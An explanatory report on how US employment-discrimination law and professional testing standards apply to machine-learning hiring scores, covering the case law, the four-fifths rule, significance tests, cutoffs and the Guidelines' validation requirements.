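# Validating machine-learning scores in hiring under the Uniform Guidelines, the Standards and the SIOP Principles

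## What are the three documents, and when do they apply to a computer's score?

Personnel selection means deciding whom to hire, promote or keep. Employers have long used tests, interviews and application forms to make these decisions, and many now also buy software that gives every applicant a score. Psychologists who work on selection ask whether such a score is related to how people later do the job. They call gathering this evidence validation, and they call a score valid to the extent that the evidence supports how employers interpret and use it. Under US discrimination law, an employer whose test or score excludes one race, sex or ethnic group far more than another must justify using it by showing that it is related to the job.

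Three documents describe the evidence an employer needs. The oldest is the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (the Guidelines), from 1978. The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is the federal agency that enforces the main US statute against job discrimination. The other two come from professional associations. They are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the Standards; 2014 edition) and the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (the Principles; fifth edition, 2018). None of the three was written with language models in mind. Whether the Guidelines apply to a computer's score depends mostly on a few definitions. The law behind those definitions developed from disputes over pencil-and-paper tests at a power station and a paper mill.

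### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. While the Senate debated the bill, several senators feared that it would outlaw testing altogether. Congress responded with section 703(h), which lets an employer act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", so long as the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Some employers then argued that they could use any professionally developed test, whatever its effects, as long as they did not intend to exclude minorities. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the official notice that introduced the Guidelines, recounts this history. The EEOC had taken the opposite view in its first testing guidelines, in 1966, which said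 that a test had to measure what a particular job required and that a test-maker's claim to expertise did not by itself justify using it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned job requirements at Duke Power's Dan River station in North Carolina, which had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII, the company had kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments open only to whites. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added a requirement that new employees who wanted a job outside Labor earn satisfactory scores on two professionally prepared aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would fail.

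Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Court of Appeals thought that settled the case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives, and that the employer had to show that a requirement bore "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". He also wrote that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had very little evidence that its requirements were related to the jobs. A vice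 president testified that the company had adopted them on its own judgment that they would generally improve the workforce, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule had gone on performing well and winning promotions without meeting it.

Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. It applies when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Unlike a disparate treatment claim, it doesn't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate.

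The U.S. Supreme Court explained much of what counts as adequate justification in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle's mill required applicants for skilled jobs to score at least 100 on one general ability test and 18 on another. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. The psychologist spent half a day at the plant and designed a study, which plant officials then ran without supervision. The study compared the test scores of 105 current employees, in ten groups of jobs, with their supervisors' rankings of them. One test correlated significantly with the rankings in three of the ten groups, and at least one of the other test's two versions did so in seven. The two tests together, which is how the mill used them, did so in two.

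The trial court accepted this as proof. The Supreme Court did not, and its reasons still read like a checklist for anyone examining a validity study:

- Nobody had analysed what the jobs required, so a correlation in one group of jobs gave no reason to trust the tests in another.
- The supervisors had ranked people by who "did a better job", and the Court saw no way to tell what any of them had in mind.
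- Most of the jobs in the study lay near the top of their lines, although the mill used the tests to screen people for entry at the bottom.
- The employees in the study were experienced and almost all white (101 of the 105), while the applicants were younger, largely inexperienced and often not white.

All four faults have close counterparts in machine learning, where a vendor may fit a model to supervisors' ratings of current employees and then apply it to job applicants. The justices also said that a study run by an interested party just before trial needs careful scrutiny. They relied on the EEOC's guidelines of the time, which they called "entitled to great deference" although the EEOC had not issued them as formal regulations.

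By the end of 1976, the government had two rival sets of guidelines, one from the EEOC and the other from the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring. After the Carter administration took office, the agencies worked out a common text. They published a draft in December 1977, received comments from more than 200 organisations and individuals, and adopted the Uniform Guidelines on August 25, 1978. They wanted the government to speak "with one voice" to the employers it regulated and to follow the same rules itself.

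The cases so far concerned tests and diplomas with fixed pass marks. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis can also apply to subjective decisions. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank with about 80 staff, had applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the judgment of supervisors, all of them white. If the analysis covered only objective criteria, Justice O'Connor wrote, the employer in *Griggs* could have added a brief interview, called the whole system subjective and gone on giving the test almost as much weight as it liked. The same reasoning extends easily to software, since a vendor can always describe its score as advice to a recruiter who makes the real decision.

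The justices split on what each side must prove. O'Connor, writing for four of them, noted that qualities such as tact or good judgment are hard to validate. She worried that employers who could not cheaply defend a subjective system might quietly adopt quotas, which Congress had said Title VII does not require. She would have required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity. The employer would then only have to produce evidence that the practice related to the job, and would not need a formal validation study even for a standardized test. Justice Blackmun and two colleagues argued that plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case directly establish the harm with statistics, so the employer must prove its justification, and that courts should not treat vague criteria more leniently than a written test.

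O'Connor's view of the burden won a majority a year later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The plaintiffs were nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries. Nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, and white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The Court held that once workers had made their initial case, the employer needed only to produce evidence of a business justification, and the burden of persuading the court stayed with the workers.

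That rule lasted two years. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 in large part to undo it, and in the purposes clause, which Open Casebook reproduces, it undertook to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used those terms before *Wards Cove*. The Act put the disparate-impact claim into Title VII itself, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), and a case now runs in three steps:

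1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects, such as women or Black applicants. If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, the plaintiff may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Producing some evidence is no longer enough.
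3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In *Albemarle* the U.S. Supreme Court had described this as another device that would serve the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship" without a similar racial effect.

The exception in the first step could matter a good deal when a recruiter combines a software score with her own impressions and keeps no record of how she combined them.

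### Who wrote the documents, and what force they have

The three-step test is statute, and courts must apply it. The Guidelines have less legal force and give the enforcement agencies' account of how an employer can meet the statute. They address employers, unions, employment agencies, and licensing and certification boards, and most of their text concerns the second step. Their wording is firmer than their name suggests. The EEOC and its partners defined "should" to mean that an action is necessary for compliance, while recognising that users sometimes have other options.

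Judges have given the agencies' views varying weight. In *Albemarle* the Court compared the mill's study with the EEOC's earlier guidelines almost point by point. Thirteen years later O'Connor treated formal validation as optional, so on her view an employer could win in court with evidence that falls short of the Guidelines. The federal government is now withdrawing the Guidelines. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to them from its hiring regulation, following a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 that they are unlawful and unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had scheduled its own rescission.

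The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the Standards together. The Standards are a professional standard for testing of every kind, from school examinations and clinical assessment to licensing and hiring, and they address the people who develop, choose and use tests. They have no legal force of their own, but they enter court cases indirectly, through expert witnesses and through the Guidelines, which are intended to be consistent with "generally accepted professional standards" and name the 1974 edition as an example. That edition is three behind the current one, but the agencies that issued the Guidelines promised to evaluate new ways of showing validity as the psychological profession came to accept them.

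The Principles cover only employee selection. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body of psychologists who study work, issues them as a statement of good practice for people who design hiring tests, run validity studies or advise employers on how they can use the results. The Principles, too, are not legally binding, but an employer's psychologist who departs from them can expect the other side's expert to question it in a lawsuit.

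### How a machine-learning score is made

Suppose a call-centre company has 1,000 applications for 100 jobs answering customers' calls, and it buys a machine-learning score from a software vendor. A machine-learning score is a number or rank that a model fitted to data gives each applicant. The vendor builds the score as follows.

The vendor starts with records of, say, 2,000 agents who have already worked for the company. For each agent, it turns facts from the application into numbers, called inputs: years of experience in customer service, the number of jobs the person left within six months, and whether certain words appear in the résumé. It also needs a training label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. Here the label is a supervisor's rating, from 0 to 100, after six months on the phones.

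The vendor could have chosen another label, such as whether the agent stayed for a year or whether a recruiter hired the person. The label determines what the model predicts. A model fitted to past hiring decisions predicts what recruiters would do, and any link between those predictions and handling calls well needs separate evidence.

Next comes the fitting. The simplest model is a weighted sum of the inputs *x*:

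score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A computer searches for the weights *w* that bring the scores of the 2,000 past agents as close as possible to their ratings, commonly by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps. Say the model has only two inputs and the fitted score is 50 points, plus 4 for each year of experience, minus 6 for each short-lived job. An applicant with three years of experience and one short-lived job gets 50 + 12 − 6 = 56.

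Commercial models may combine thousands of inputs in ways too complex for a formula this short, and even the vendor may struggle to explain why one applicant scored higher than another. A model with that many weights can also match past cases by chance, so careful vendors leave some records out of the fitting and check the model's predictions against them.

Finally, the company sets a cutoff score of 60 and rejects everyone below it, including the applicant with 56, who would have passed with one more year of experience. Recruiters then interview the remaining applicants in order of score until they have filled the 100 jobs. The company is using the score both as a screen and as a ranking. The EEOC and the other agencies drew the same distinction in 1978 and warned that ranking is likely to have a greater adverse effect than only screening out unqualified applicants.

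A video-interview score is usually built in much the same way. The inputs are features of a recorded answer, such as the words in its transcript, and the label may be ratings that human interviewers gave to earlier recordings. A language model's rating is produced differently. The developer has already trained the model on a very large amount of text, and the employer supplies only a job description, a résumé and an instruction to rate the match from 1 to 10. Unless someone trains the model further on the company's records, no outcome from any call centre goes into the score. The vendor's weighted sum has at least been compared with supervisors' ratings, but the language model's rating has not, so the employer has to find evidence from scratch that it is related to anything about the work.

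### Which scores the Guidelines cover

The Guidelines apply to selection procedures, which section 16Q defines broadly as "any measure, combination of measures, or procedure" used as a basis for an employment decision. The examples range from paper-and-pencil tests to physical, educational and experience requirements to "informal or casual interviews and unscored application forms". Employment decisions include hiring, promotion, demotion, referral and retention. Selection for training or transfer may also count if it leads to one of these decisions.

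The definition applies whether a person or a computer does the measuring. It covers an unscored application form, so it also covers a résumé ranker that scores the form. It covers interviews, so it also covers a video-interview score. A language model's rating is a measure, however the model produced it, and becomes a selection procedure once the company lets it influence who gets a call back.

The words "as a basis" leave the most room for argument. A vendor might say that recruiters see the score but remain free to open any file they like. The score is a basis for the decision if recruiters work down the list from the top and stop when the jobs are filled, but not if they ignore it. Because the definition also covers a "combination of measures", it is hard to argue that the score falls outside it just because a recruiter also glances at the résumé. The company's own records should show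 how recruiters use the score.

The EEOC and the other agencies expressly excluded recruitment practices from the definition, having in mind employers that were trying to attract groups they had once turned away. On a natural reading, software that controls who sees an online job advertisement is recruiting, and software that ranks the people who respond is selection. Tools that search for promising candidates who never applied are harder to classify, and the 1978 text offers little guidance on them.

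The Guidelines also do not apply to an employer's duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, or to its duties toward disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. This matters for software in particular, because a video-scoring model might give a lower score to an applicant with a speech impairment, and a résumé model might infer age from a graduation date. Both applicants could turn to other statutes, but the call-centre company could follow the Guidelines fully without ever checking for either problem.

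The EEOC text of the Guidelines requires employers to validate a selection procedure only where it has adverse impact, defined as a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies' rule of thumb for adverse impact is a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. The agencies encouraged every employer to use valid procedures, even where there is no adverse impact. An employer that does find adverse impact may change or drop the procedure instead of validating it.

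Taken literally, this means that the call-centre company could replace its score with a lottery. With 1,000 applicants, the groups would probably succeed at similar rates, so the company would owe the agencies no evidence of validity, even though a random draw predicts nothing. A psychologist working from the Standards or the Principles starts with the claim that a score contains information about the applicant, and wants evidence for that claim whatever the pass rates are. Under the Guidelines, the company first has to count how many applicants in each group pass the cutoff of 60.

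## How is adverse impact measured, and what changes when software ranks applicants?

Section 4 of the Guidelines sets out the calculation. Suppose that 400 of the call centre's 1,000 applicants are white and 200 are Black, and that no other group passes at a higher rate than the white applicants. If 120 white and 42 Black applicants score 60 or more, their selection rates (the share of each group that passes) are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. This is below the 0.80 threshold in the agencies' four-fifths rule, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

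The adverse impact ratio is quick to calculate, but deciding whom to count, and at what stage of hiring, takes much longer. Ranking all applicants by score adds another difficulty, because the ratio changes with how far down the list the employer goes.

### Which groups, and compared with whom

Six months after issuing the Guidelines, the agencies published official answers to employers' questions in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). In one example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The employer divides each other group's rate by the white rate, which is the highest, and gets ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio is below four-fifths. The comparison group is always the one with the highest rate, so white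 or male applicants can be the disadvantaged group.

An employer compares men with women and, separately, compares five racial and ethnic groups (Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white). In hiring, it should include any group that makes up at least 2% of the labour force in the area or more than 2% of the applicants. It can leave smaller groups out of the calculation but must keep records on them. If the call-centre agents work from home, the area might be the whole country.

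The Guidelines call for these calculations job by job. An employer that gives everyone the same test and uses it the same way for several jobs may pool the results to see whether the test itself has adverse impact, but it still has to check how people end up in particular jobs.

The agencies meant the 0.80 threshold as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a definition of discrimination. They denied that the rule would let employers discriminate by up to 20%. Section 4D of the Guidelines has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.80 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting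 has brought in women or minority candidates who differ from their group's usual applicants.

### Telling a gap from chance

Even if a score had nothing to do with race, two groups would rarely pass at exactly the same rate. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of applicants in the two groups, p₁ and p₂ their selection rates, and p the selection rate of both groups taken together. Then:

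z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, roughly the size of a typical chance difference. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. At the call centre, 162 of the 600 applicants passed, so p is 0.27 and the denominator is about 0.038. The gap of 0.09 gives a z of about 2.3. The difference is therefore statistically significant, and the company's ratio is also below four-fifths.

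A small firm that interviews 6 of 20 white applicants and 2 of 10 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.67, slightly worse than the call centre's, but its z is only about 0.6. Because z is unreliable with so few people, a statistician would use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible result directly. If the firm had chosen the eight interviewees at random, two or fewer would have been Black about 45% of the time.

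The EEOC offered an even simpler check in 1979, which is whether changing one decision reverses the result. In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75. If one of the white hires had been Black, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The result would also reverse at the small firm, where moving one interview to the other group would give rates of 25% and 30%. The agencies said they would not ask for evidence of validity in such cases unless the lower rate lasted long enough to form a pattern.

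A national retailer has the opposite problem. It screens 40,000 white applicants and 20,000 Black applicants, and passes 30% of the white applicants and 29% of the Black applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.97, well above four-fifths, but z is about 2.5, higher than at the call centre. Another 200 Black applicants would have passed if their pass rate had matched the white rate.

For the same pair of selection rates, z grows with the sample size, while the ratio does not change. With a million applicants in each group and a pass rate around 30%, a gap of about 0.13 percentage points is enough for significance. A vendor that pools data from all its customers is therefore likely to find a significant difference in almost any score. In 1979 the agencies relied mainly on the ratio because they were worried about the opposite problem, that a significance test on a small sample will often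 miss even a large real difference.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. That assumption is doubtful if one person sends the same résumé to a dozen of the retailer's openings and the same model scores it every time. Counting that person as twelve applicants will usually make z too large.

### What courts do with the two measures

Judges often express a gap in standard deviations, as z does. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district in suburban St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. The claim was intentional discrimination, but the Court's statistical reasoning is just as useful in disparate-impact cases. The Court repeated a guideline from an earlier jury-selection case that, in a large sample, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes it doubtful that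 race played no part.

The result depended heavily on which labour market the district's hires were compared with. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with teachers in St. Louis and its surrounding county, 15.4% of whom were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine the right labour market, and said that reliable data on actual applicants would be very relevant. Hiring software now gives most of its users such data, at least in principle.

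The impact ratio and the significance test gave conflicting results in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The city's police department tested officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine. The plaintiffs said the test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people, which the department's experts disputed. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The difference was 7.14 standard deviations, but the impact ratio was 0.99 because about 98.7% of the tests on Black officers and cadets and about 99.7% of those on white ones were negative.

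The trial judge had found the four-fifths rule decisive. According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), lawyers who wrote about that ruling, the judge thought the question was "not even close" because Black officers passed at 97% or more of the white rate. The appeals court reversed, holding that plaintiffs who show a statistically significant disparity do not also have to show that it is practically significant, meaning large enough to matter.

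The judges could find no workable way to measure practical significance, though they saw why a gap might have to be large enough to matter. With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, and the EEOC's own regulation refers to practical as well as statistical terms. But they thought the four-fifths rule gave absurd results. They imagined a department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. Since 82% of the Black officers and 100% of the white officers keep their jobs, the ratio is 0.82 and the rule indicates no adverse impact. A raise for 1% of white officers and 0.6% of Black officers would fail the rule, although it affects far fewer people and does them less harm.

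The same arithmetic applies to any software that rejects only a small share of applicants, such as a filter for incomplete or suspicious applications. If at least 80% of every group passes, no impact ratio can fall below 0.80, even if everyone rejected belongs to one group. Comparing rejection rates is far more informative for such a filter. In Boston, for example, tests on Black officers were almost five times as likely to be positive.

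The First Circuit thought the later steps of a lawsuit would deal with most trivial disparities. An employer can still justify its practice, and the smaller the disparity, the harder it is for a plaintiff to prove that an alternative would reduce it. But the employer would still have to pay for the lawsuit. Other courts have been more willing to consider the size of a disparity. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York found no disparate impact where a difference was statistically significant but small. The national retailer, with its ratio of 0.97 and z of 2.5, might have to justify its screen in Boston but not in New York.

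### Why a fair total does not excuse an unfair stage

Hiring usually has several stages, and section 4C of the Guidelines begins with their combined result, or "bottom line". If the process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies will not normally expect the employer to examine or validate each stage. If it does, the employer should look for the stage responsible.

The agencies made exceptions, for example where courts had already found that a requirement, such as a minimum height, was unrelated to similar jobs. They also explained that the bottom line was a policy about where to spend their enforcement budgets. It did not limit the EEOC when it investigated an individual's complaint.

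The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) showed how little the policy protects an employer in a lawsuit. Connecticut required state employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written examination. The pass rate for the 48 Black candidates was 54%, about 68% of the rate for the 259 white candidates. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees sued over the examination. More than a year later, and about a month before trial, the state made promotions from the list of people who had passed, using what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action program. The state promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, so the bottom line favoured Black candidates.

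The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence. Title VII protects individuals, and the people who had failed gained nothing from the promotion of others of the same race. The examination had kept them out of the competition, so the state had to show that the examination was related to the job.

The call centre's cutoff of 60 is the same kind of barrier, so hiring generously among the Black applicants who pass would not protect the company against claims by those who failed. Justice Powell, dissenting in *Teal*, suggested that the ruling would not apply to a process that combines several measures without letting any one of them eliminate a candidate. A vendor could try that argument if its score only adds points to a recruiter's total. The argument would be harder to make if recruiters never open the files of low-scoring applicants.

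Measuring each stage also shows which one causes the adverse impact. In a variant of the call-centre example, the software first asks whether applicants can work nights and drops the 40 of 400 white applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants who cannot. The vendor's model then scores the remaining 360 white and 140 Black applicants, and 120 and 42 of them pass. The pass rates are 33.3% and 30%, so the vendor can truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.90 for its score, but the question about nights has a ratio of 0.78 (70% divided by 90%).

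The process as a whole still has a ratio of 0.70, because the ratios of successive stages multiply when the same group is ahead at each one. Three stages with ratios of 0.90, each above the 0.80 threshold, would produce an overall ratio of 0.73. An employer could therefore receive a passing report from each of three vendors and still have a process that fails the four-fifths rule.

### Why a model has no single impact ratio

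A high-school diploma requirement, like the one in *Griggs*, divides applicants into those who meet it and those who don't, so the employer can calculate a single adverse impact ratio for it. When a machine-learning score places applicants on a scale, the ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff.

Suppose the scores of two groups both follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread, and that the averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Most of the two curves overlap. If a share *q* of the higher-scoring group passes, the impact ratio is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − 0.25) / *q*, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. For four possible cutoffs this gives:

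| Higher-scoring group passing | Lower-scoring group passing | Impact ratio | Lower-scoring group's rejection rate ÷ the other group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.9% | 0.94 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.01 |

The model is the same in every row, but its scores pass the four-fifths rule easily with a lenient cutoff and fail it badly with a strict one. This happens because a normal curve thins out quickly at its upper end, so a small difference in averages leaves proportionally fewer of the lower-scoring group among the very highest scores. Rejection rates, by contrast, differ most in relative terms when the cutoff is lenient.

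Two groups with the same average score can still pass at different rates if one group's scores are more spread out, so comparing averages alone can miss adverse impact. Suppose one group's standard deviation is four-fifths of the other's. If the employer sets a cutoff that 10% of the more spread-out group passes, the other group's impact ratio is about 0.55. If 90% of the more spread-out group passes, the other group passes slightly more often.

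When a company ranks applicants, the cutoff is often the point at which the jobs run out. The call centre might interview half its applicants in a busy season and a tenth in a quiet one. On the curves in the table, that change alone would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.63. A surge of applications for the same number of jobs would also lower it. A vendor's advertised ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff used to calculate it. New York City's audit formula for scoring tools, for instance, compares how often each group scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. The ratio at each cutoff the employer might realistically use is more informative.

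Under the Guidelines, employers also need to justify the cutoff itself. They should normally set it in line with the proficiency they expect of their workforce. They may set it higher if they rank applicants on a properly validated procedure and those below the higher cutoff would have little chance of a job anyway, but they should then consider how much adverse impact the higher cutoff has. If ranking has more adverse impact than screening out unqualified applicants, employers also need enough evidence of validity to justify ranking.

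Choosing a cutoff is harder when many applicants have the same score. A language model that rates résumés from 1 to 10 may give hundreds of people an 8. Raising the cutoff from 8 to 9 could then shrink the interview list from half the applicants to a handful, and the employer could choose a number in between only by breaking the ties.

Vendors also update their models, so a year of records may combine the results of several versions. In *Jones*, the drug test had changed more than a dozen times in eight years. The plaintiffs pooled all eight years to prove a disparity and then argued that the department had to defend each version separately. The First Circuit did not let them do both. An employer that pools versions of a model to get a bigger sample will probably face the same objection if it later treats them as separate procedures.

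### Who counts as an applicant, and in which group?

A selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number of applicants, so it depends on who counts as an applicant. In 1979 the EEOC described an applicant as someone who "has indicated an interest in being considered", and said the exact definition depends on how the employer recruits. Online job boards can let people submit a stored profile with one click, so the count can include people who barely considered the job.

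If a recruiting campaign brought the call centre 100 more Black applicants and none of them passed, the Black selection rate would drop from 21% to 14% and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.47, even though no earlier applicant's result had changed. Section 4D's exception for special recruiting covers this situation.

Someone who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts as an applicant, and that might include a person who gives up halfway through a recorded video interview. But if the interview puts off one group much more than another, the employer may have to justify requiring it. For promotions, the 1979 answers cover "candidates" whom an employer considers without inviting applications, and treat the method of finding them as a selection procedure. Software that searches staff files for people to promote therefore falls under the Guidelines.

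To measure adverse impact, an employer has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. If there are many applicants, they may use a suitable sample. If an employer hasn't kept these records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the federal enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact.

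Applicants can leave the question blank, though. Suppose another 50 people apply to the call centre without giving their race, all of them either white or Black, and 20 of them pass. If the 20 are white and the other 30 are Black, the impact ratio is 0.55. If the races are reversed, Black applicants have a slightly higher pass rate than white applicants. Fewer than 8% of the 650 forms are incomplete, but the missing answers could determine whether the results show adverse impact against Black applicants. Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they measure chance variation and treat the group labels as known.

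Data on race and sex may become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies count people by race and sex, and the related recordkeeping. Its preliminary view was that collecting these figures from everyone might be unconstitutional and might encourage employers to discriminate. The main report, the EEO-1, covers employees, so it could never be used to calculate an impact ratio for applicants. The Guidelines have a separate recordkeeping rule. The EEOC would also still request records when investigating a particular charge, but an employer that had stopped asking applicants about race would have little to provide.

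Another gap concerns combined groups, such as Black women. In 1979 the EEOC saw no obligation to compare them with, for example, white men. It reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have adverse impact on a subgroup. That reasoning can fail. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 30 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women pass. The ratio of pass rates is 0.83 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, and also for women compared with men. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, but Black women pass at only 0.67 times the rate of everyone else.

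A model that combines thousands of inputs could plausibly produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. Detecting the pattern takes a lot of data, because each further division leaves fewer people in each group. With 100 people in each group, the gap between Black women and white men has a z of about 1.6, which is not statistically significant.

### How a rule of thumb became a software metric

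Many engineers know the four-fifths rule as a line of code. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace that version to a computer-science paper from 2015. The paper defined disparate impact as a property of a dataset, which exists when:

Pr(favourable outcome | minority) / Pr(favourable outcome | majority) ≤ 0.8

Section 4D of the Guidelines describes what certain agencies will generally regard as evidence of adverse impact in employment cases, and the formula turns that into a definition. It extends the rule from hiring to any favourable outcome, and from race and sex to any attribute with two values. It also compares the minority's rate with the majority's instead of with the highest rate of any group, which can change the result. If 40% of a minority and 30% of the majority pass, the Guidelines give a ratio of 0.75, which indicates adverse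 impact on the majority, while the formula gives 1.33 and no finding.

Developers then built the formula into widely used software for checking models. Watkins and colleagues examined seven such tools in early 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, treated any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, even for measures other than selection rates, such as false-positive rates. Audit-AI's documentation described the 0.80 ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but at least one data scientist who used it looked for one, found 80% in a rival tool and applied that.

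A vendor may adjust its model until the impact ratio reaches 0.80, and the employer may mistake that result for legal clearance. According to the paper, a court also has to consider who belongs in the comparison, which statistical test fits the facts, whether the employer can justify the practice and whether a better alternative exists. A toolkit cannot settle those questions from outcome data alone.

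The four-fifths rule can be relevant to a legal finding, so the paper overstates its case in calling it irrelevant. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, for example, has used the rule as a starting point alongside other statistical tests.

The ratio is still worth calculating because it measures the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. A large real disparity in a small sample will also show up in the ratio before it is statistically significant. Even in *Jones*, the First Circuit accepted that the four-fifths rule could help agencies choose cases and could serve employers that do not want to run more elaborate statistics. A ratio below 0.80 is a good reason to investigate, but a higher one is weak reassurance, especially if the sample is large or the software rejects only a few people.

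### The EEOC's 2023 document on algorithms

In May 2023 the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a technical assistance document, applied these rules to software. It reused the agencies' 1979 example, in which 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants succeed, but made the selection procedure a personality test scored by an algorithm. The ratio of the selection rates was still 0.50. The document confirmed that the Guidelines cover algorithmic tools that make or inform employment decisions, and that employers can check these tools for adverse impact the same way as any other procedure.

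Some of its advice went further than the older texts:

- An employer may be responsible for a tool that a vendor designed or runs, even if the vendor wrongly assured it that the tool had no adverse impact.
- Passing the four-fifths rule might not be enough to satisfy the EEOC when someone files a charge. Employers may want to ask a vendor whether it relied on that rule or on a test of statistical significance.
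- Adverse impact on a combination of characteristics counts too. The example was Asian women, a group the 1979 answers had not required employers to examine.

The document had no binding force, described itself as a restatement of existing law, and lasted about 20 months. *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, January 27, 2025) reported that the agency had recently taken down its material on AI discrimination. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), from the law firm Cooley, places the removal of this document after Andrea Lucas became acting chair and links it to the new administration's orders on AI. As the National Law Review pointed out, taking down guidance does not repeal Title VII, so employers' liability did not change.

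Even while it was in force, the document covered only the first step of the three-step legal test, and it expressly did not address whether a tool validly measures anything the job requires. With a ratio of 0.70 and a z of 2.3, the call centre would have to answer that question itself or choose its agents another way.

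## What do the Uniform Guidelines accept as proof that a procedure is valid?

The call centre's score has adverse impact, so under the Guidelines the company has to validate it, change it or drop it. For employers that choose to validate, section 14 of the EEOC text sets minimum standards for three kinds of study:

- A criterion-related study compares people's scores with measures of how well they do the job.
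- A content validity study shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- A construct validity study shows that the procedure measures an underlying trait, such as honesty, and that the trait matters for doing the job well.

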